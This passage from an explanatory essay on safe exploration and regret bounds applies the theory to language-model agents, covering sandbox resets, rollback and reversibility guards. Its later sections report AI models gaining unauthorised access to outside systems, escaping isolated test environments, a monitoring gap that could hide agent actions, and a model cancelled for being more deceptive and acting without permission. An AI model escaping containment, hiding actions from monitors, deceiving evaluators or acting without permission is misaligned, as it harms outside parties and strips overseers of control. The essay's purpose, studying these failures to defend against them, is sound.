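- The best action in $P$ is worse by at least $c$ than the best safe action overall.

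Any learner that starts with $P$ and must stay safe then has a regret of at least

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \ge cT.$$

To prove this, we can give the learner the exact value of the constraint at every action in $P$. It then has all the information that actions in $P$ could provide. It still can't leave $P$ without risking a violation, so it loses at least $c$ in every round.

The bound holds without correction if the learner may never risk a violation. Sridharan and Yoo also state it for guarantees that hold with high probability, where it needs a correction. If each of $N$ outside actions may be unsafe with probability up to $\delta$, the learner can choose at random and leave $P$ with a total probability of up to $N\delta$. In the earlier example of a hundred tracks with one trap, the learner can pick a track at random if $\delta$ is 1%. If $\delta$ is one in a million, it can leave with a probability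 of at most one in 10,000, so the bound barely changes.

A better seed removes the problem for linear constraints. If every action within a distance $b$ of zero is safe, Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm achieves regret of order $(d/b)\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions, so halving $b$ doubles the bound. The algorithm selects a preferred action and scales it down until it can certify that the result is safe, much as the robot learned about carrying 19 kg by carrying 5 kg. They also show that no such condition on the seed is needed if the learner only has to keep its *total* violation growing more slowly than $T$, which supports the case for accepting limited harm.

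### When learning uses up the safety margin

Even informative safe actions may not be enough if each one uses up part of the safety margin. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) studies how much a learner can find out before the margin is gone. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

In its main example, a controller runs a device that may overheat, such as a motor. At each step it chooses a command $u$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $u$. The command uses up $\theta u^2$ of the motor's *thermal headroom*, the amount of heat it can still take. The value of $\theta$ is 0 for a healthy motor, which can run at full power forever, and 1 for a worn one. The motor starts with headroom $d_0 = 2$ and never cools down. The controller can't measure the headroom, but after each command it receives a reading of $\theta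 u$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$.

This controller has a perfect backup, because switching the motor off is safe whenever it hasn't yet overheated. The difficulty is finding out whether the motor is healthy without damaging it if it's worn.

Saligrama defines *commitment* as the first action after which no safe continuation would remain if the alternative model were true. Here the target model is the healthy motor and the alternative is the worn one, so the controller commits when the sum of its squared commands first exceeds 2. It has to choose the committing command before it receives the resulting reading. That reading could be very informative, but by then a worn motor would already have overheated.

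*Precommitment information* is the most evidence a safe controller can collect before this point. Saligrama measures it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observations under the two models, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the observations are under the true model than under the alternative. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. One nat typically shifts the odds in favor of the true model by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

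A command $u$ provides $u^2/2$ nats of evidence, and the squared commands before commitment add up to at most 2, so the controller can collect at most 1 nat. Two commands at full power reach this limit, and so do 200 commands of 0.1. Using smaller commands makes the headroom last longer but doesn't increase the total evidence the controller can collect.

Saligrama allows a violation with probability at most $1/T^2$ in a run of $T$ steps, which is one in 100 million for $T = 10{,}000$. To commit usually when the motor is healthy but almost never when it is worn, a controller needs evidence that favors a healthy motor by about 100 million to one, or 18.4 nats. A longer run increases this requirement but does not add to the 1 nat of evidence available.

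The main theorem converts the shortage of evidence into lost reward. A simple version of the bound is

$$R_T \ge G\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-I} - \alpha\right) - \zeta,$$

where:

- $R_T$ is the regret if the target model is true.
- $I$ is the precommitment information.
- $\alpha$ is the highest probability with which a safe controller may commit if the alternative is true.
- $G$ is the reward that the controller can earn only by committing.
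- $\zeta$ is a correction for the rare runs that break the safety limit.

The argument is that a controller with little evidence must behave similarly under both models. It must almost always refrain from committing when the motor is worn, so it must also often refrain when the motor is healthy.

At full power, a healthy motor earns 10,000 units in 10,000 steps. A controller that never commits can earn at most $\sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000} \approx 141$ units, by using the same tiny command at every step. $G$ is therefore about 9,859, and the simple bound gives a regret of at least 1,813. Under the theorem's exact version, a controller with 1 nat of evidence can commit on a healthy motor at most about 7% of the time, so its regret is at least about 9,190. The regret is linear because $G$ grows in proportion to $T$ while the evidence doesn't grow.

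The regret is smaller when there is less to gain from committing. Suppose the better motor has $\theta = 0.25$ instead of being perfect. A controller given this value can earn at most 283 units in 10,000 steps, compared with 141 for one that plans for the worst case. A learner still loses a constant fraction of the difference between these two earnings, but the difference grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

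Saligrama also proves linear regret for a linear-quadratic control problem in which the controller doesn't know which of two inputs uses up the margin. Schiffer and Janson's learner avoids linear regret on their linear system because noise and small variations in its commands keep producing data while it stays within its limits.

Changing the machine can help when the evidence doesn't exist, which better estimation can't do. If the motor recovers 0.1 units of headroom per step, the controller gains an extra 0.05 nats per step and has 18.4 nats after about 350 steps. A different sensor can also be enough. If the controller stops after using one unit of headroom and can measure the remaining headroom directly, with the same noise as before, each reading provides half a nat without using more headroom, so it needs about 37 readings.

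Evidence can improve a controller's performance even if it doesn't fully identify the danger. In one of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components is drifting toward failure, and the controller has 36 steps to inspect them one at a time. After that, it has to protect every component it hasn't ruled out, which reduces its output. On average, the controller narrowed the list to 3.6 components and earned 39% of the possible reward, compared with 16% for a controller that protected all eight.

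### When safe tests can be repeated

Saligrama also proves a positive result for machines whose safe tests can be repeated. In the accompanying example, a car starts each trial one metre from a wall. It chooses a speed $v$, which is also its reward, then brakes as hard as it can. Its braking strength $\theta$ is unknown but between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s². The car stops in time if $v^2 \le 2\theta$. After each stop, it gets a reading of $\theta$ with a standard error of 0.3, then returns to the starting point.

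The car chooses its speed as if its braking strength were at the lower end of its confidence interval. It begins at 1.0 m/s, which is safe even with the weakest possible brakes. Suppose the true braking strength is 1, so the highest safe speed is 1.41 m/s. Suppose also that the car plans for 5,000 trials and its estimates happen to be exact. After 100 stops, it can rely on a braking strength of 0.81 and drive at 1.27 m/s. After 1,000 stops, it can drive at 1.37 m/s.

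The general theorem assumes that:

- the unknown quantity is a single fixed number, and lower guesses are more cautious;
- a test based on a guess at or below the true value is safe, and afterwards the system returns to a common state;
- each test provides at least a minimum amount of information;
- the loss of reward is at most proportional to the error of the guess.

The loss in trial $t$ then shrinks like $\sqrt{\log T/t}$, and the regret over $T$ trials is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The probability of any violation is at most $1/T^2$.

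In the braking example, each stop gives about 1.4 nats of information for distinguishing a braking strength of 1 from 0.5, which is more than the motor's controller can collect in its entire run. Braking hard is both the safest and the most informative thing the car can do. Returning to the starting point also restores the full metre of stopping distance.

The car still needs the confidence interval, no matter how many readings it has. If it used the average of its readings instead, it would overestimate its braking strength half the time and hit the wall in half of its trials. More data would make the collisions less severe but not less frequent.

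### Why SOOPER can still have low regret

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm SOOPER is safe from the first run and has sublinear regret. This result and Saligrama's lower bound make different assumptions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

| | SOOPER | Motor with limited headroom | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Number of runs, $N$ | Length of one run, $T$ | Number of trials, $T$ |
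| Safety margin | Full budget in every run | Never restored | Full distance in every trial |
| What the limit applies to | Expected cost of each run | Probability of any violation | Probability of any violation |
| Regret | About $\sqrt{N}$ for very smooth dynamics | Proportional to $T$ | About $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |

The most important difference is the reset. Suppose someone restores the motor's lost headroom every 100 steps. The controller can then collect up to 1 nat in each 100-step run, so it needs about 19 cautious runs to reach 18.4 nats. It loses about 86 units of reward in each, or about 1,600 in total, and can then run a healthy motor at full power. The number of cautious runs grows only logarithmically with total time, so the regret is sublinear. SOOPER's theorem does not cover how regret grows with the length of a single run.

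Switching the motor off never causes wear, so it would satisfy SOOPER's demanding assumption about its prior policy. That assumption doesn't explain the difference, but the form of the safety limit may partly explain it. Saligrama notes that the lower bound need not apply if the limit is a budget for total violations, which may let the controller commit more often.

Resets alone aren't enough to reach good performance, since the learner in Sridharan and Yoo's problem also starts afresh in every round. SOOPER's regret proof also requires that safe runs provide information about the places where its safety rule would interrupt the optimal policy.

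A learner doesn't need resets if it can restore its own safety margin. Prajapat and colleagues' SageDynX learns to perform well in a single run, but it assumes a safe set in which the learner can steer from any point to any other. For a worn motor, the only such set is staying switched off, because every other command reduces its safety margin and no command restores it.

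## Whether the assumptions hold for language-model agents

Resets should be easy for an agent that acts only through software, because engineers can restore a computer from a saved copy in minutes, whereas they can't restore the headroom a motor loses to wear. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model receives a task in words, calls software tools that change files, databases or websites, and reads each result before choosing its next call. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, running the trials in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that they can delete and recreate afterwards.

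In safe exploration terms, the sandbox provides the reset, refusing a task or stopping partway is the backup controller, and an earlier model with a good record is the safe baseline policy. These matches, and the later comparisons with the theory, are the author's interpretation, not findings from the works on software agents.

### Where the matches are loose

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 subscribers from an old billing system to a new one. For each subscriber, it opens a new account, closes the old one and sends a confirmation email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes such an agent's context, which is everything it has read and inferred so far, from the state of the world. A program can always roll back the context by deleting the most recent part, but it can only partly roll back the world.

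The sandbox adds a further division. Let $E$ be the agent's context, $S$ the contents of the sandbox and $O$ everything outside it. Recreating the sandbox has the effect

$$(E, S, O) \;\to\; (E_0, S_0, O).$$

This is a full reset only if $O$ hasn't changed, so it depends on the sandbox being isolated. The reset is complete if the agent practises on a copy of the billing systems and its emails are never delivered. If it works on the real systems, the emails it has sent stay in subscribers' inboxes after the reset.

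Stopping is a less reliable backup for a language-model agent than for a car. A parked car stays parked, but suppose an agent is moving 1,000 subscribers to a new billing system. If it stops after opening all the new accounts and closing 400 old ones, 600 subscribers will have two accounts, and both systems will bill them next month. Refusing the task at the outset avoids this, but then nothing gets done. A program that applied the switching rule would have to check before every call whether stopping right after that call would be harmless.

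The earlier model's record has the same weakness as that of the site's old delivery program. A year of answering subscribers' questions without serious complaints would be weak evidence about what the model would do with permission to close their accounts, and even weaker evidence about what a newer model would do.

A constrained MDP also needs a cost signal, and no single signal covers everything an agent could do wrong. Engineers can count wrongly closed accounts, but that count misses an email that reveals one subscriber's address to another. People have no fixed standard for repairing harm either. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,130 judgments between pairs of recovery plans and found that what people valued shifted with the context. They sometimes preferred a quick, targeted repair to a comprehensive one. The paper also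 trained a model on these judgments to rank an agent's candidate plans, and human evaluators rated the resulting recoveries above those of agents without the model. It also introduced BackBench, 50 computer tasks that test recovery from a harmful state. The theory takes the safe set as given, but for these agents someone first has to decide which states count as recovered.

### Undoing what an agent has done

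In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) recalls, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it. *Revisable by Design* requires a single undoing action $a^{-1}$, with

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id},$$

where $\mathrm{id}$ leaves everything as it was. This is stricter than returnability, which requires only a route back to some known safe set.

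*Revisable by Design* puts actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file, in a separate class called *idempotent*. Its formula for this class, $\mathrm{exec}(a) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{exec}(a)$, is too weak, because it requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. A safety program that used the formula without the accompanying description could therefore classify a deletion as needing no undo.

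An agent can often undo an action only if someone saved the right information beforehand. To reverse an overwrite, for example, it needs a copy of the old contents. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) builds this dependence into a five-level scale of reversibility. Its rules take into account a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, since the same tool may create a new file or overwrite an old one. They also specify which earlier state the system has to capture. In tests with files, databases, web browsers and the version-control program Git, recovery depended on what the system had captured, what had changed since, and which recovery route it used. For instance, restoring last night's copy of the billing database would bring back the 400 closed accounts but erase this morning's payments.

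Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They could compare 481 of these ratings with the tools' own annotations, and the annotations implied a different rating for 118 of them, about a quarter. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the registry. The ratings are therefore still uncertain, and their errors carry over to any guard that relies on them.

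They then applied such a guard, which holds risky actions for approval, to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could trace its success to a particular action. The guard held that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing held it in 18. The guard made only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But 29 successes out of 29 are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, by the same calculation as for untested backups. And because the runs were recordings, no attacker could adapt to the guard.

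Other systems try to undo actions themselves. *POLAR* describes two. SagaLLM, from 2025, prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the workflow, and if something fails, it runs these actions in reverse order. For a subscriber whose move has gone wrong, it would reopen the old account and then close the new one. STRATUS, from 2026, divides the work into limited transactions, saves the state before each, and keeps a stack of the actions taken. It uses a severity score to decide whether to keep a transaction or have a separate agent undo it. This score is effectively a cost function, and if it measured only failed payments, 400 misleading emails would not trigger an undo.

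*POLAR* criticizes these systems for letting people audit a rollback only after it has been executed. It proposes working out the recovery path in advance, as Koller and colleagues' planner does for physical machines.

A rollback can also help an agent complete its task. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together. If it restored only the environment, the context would still list accounts as closed after the rollback had reopened them. The agent keeps a memory of what it tried, so it can avoid repeating the mistake, much as SafeOpt keeps its readings from one trial to the next. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback, with a reason, when it is making no progress or has found a wrong assumption. The request can't change the environment. The tool is useful for abandoning a bad plan, but as a safety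 measure it has the same weakness as a learner that must recognize when to ask a mentor, because the agent has to notice the mistake first.

None of this can recall a message that someone has already read. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough state before every destructive action to reverse it, but concedes that sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services may be impossible to undo, so it recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. A second email can compensate for the first by correcting it, but it doesn't restore the earlier state.

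*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the field, and rollback of outside effects such as payments rarer still. It also shows that cutting back the context is not always enough, because an agent may have stored a false conclusion in its permanent memory, which has to be undone separately. Two widely used benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent's action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. Newer benchmarks such as *SecondChance* (2026) deal with recovery directly. The survey adds that a later rollback is possible only if the system records what an action affected at the time it acts.

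### Sandboxes that were not isolated

The reset depends on isolation, and events in 2026 showed that developers could be wrong about it for months. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Each model's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the internet reachable. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company knew of the fault until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July.

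In one case, a model published harmful code that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Deleting the sandbox could not have undone the effects, because they were in $O$.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found the incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. It would be a mistake to treat this as a failure rate per run, because runs that share a configuration share its faults. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation in the same test. Thousands of uneventful runs are therefore much weaker evidence of isolation than thousands of independent trials would be. Checking the connection directly would have given better evidence, and Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

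In the proofs' terms, the set of plausible models did not include the true dynamics, so a failure probability $\delta$ calculated over that set would not have guaranteed safety.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but in September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents test the isolation and closed the further gaps they found before resuming training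 on 1 October.

Anthropic's models used a connection that was open by mistake, which a careful check could have found, but the July escape from OpenAI's environment depended on the models' abilities. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one, unlike the edge of a building site, which doesn't get weaker as the robot gets smarter. A test of the reset is therefore evidence only about models roughly as capable as the one used in the test. Similarly, the Ant's recovery policy did worse when a different learner handed over control.

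OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, which the company intends to keep until better safeguards justify wider access. This brings training closer to a true reset, because a message to a stored page reaches nobody. However, the trained agent will later meet live websites and real recipients that it could not affect during training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

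### Making the case before a training run

If no single safeguard is certain to work, a developer can at least explain beforehand why the safeguards together should be enough. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries do this with a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

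On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account of the guidelines. The documentation has to cover three safeguards:

- *Alignment training.* Developers review the training data, by hand and with agents, and repair flawed tasks in which a model could earn reward by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises that it is in a test.
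- *Containment.* Developers secure both the sandbox and the systems that host it in several layers, and keep searching for gaps. They store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* A live system has to catch known kinds of misbehavior. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone else on the team then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

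Pausing a training run is a better backup than stopping an agent halfway through a billing change, because a paused run in a closed sandbox resembles a parked robot. But pausing only prevents further harm. Under the OpenAI guidelines described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should therefore also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence.

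The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not deployment of the finished model. Once deployed, a model usually works outside a sandbox, and the emails it sends are real. OpenAI later described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public.

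It is also unclear whether outsiders can check such a case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks that, if OpenAI implements them fully, they would be far ahead of present practice.

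Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. This resembles SafeOpt's step-by-step expansion, except that nobody has anything like a Lipschitz constant to bound the change from one model to the next. OpenAI cites a related problem, the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability, as a reason its safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

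A new model can be less safe than its predecessor. According to thezvi, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive in tests than its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could not have used GPT-6 Astra's record to show that the new model was safe, and it found the difference only by testing the new model.
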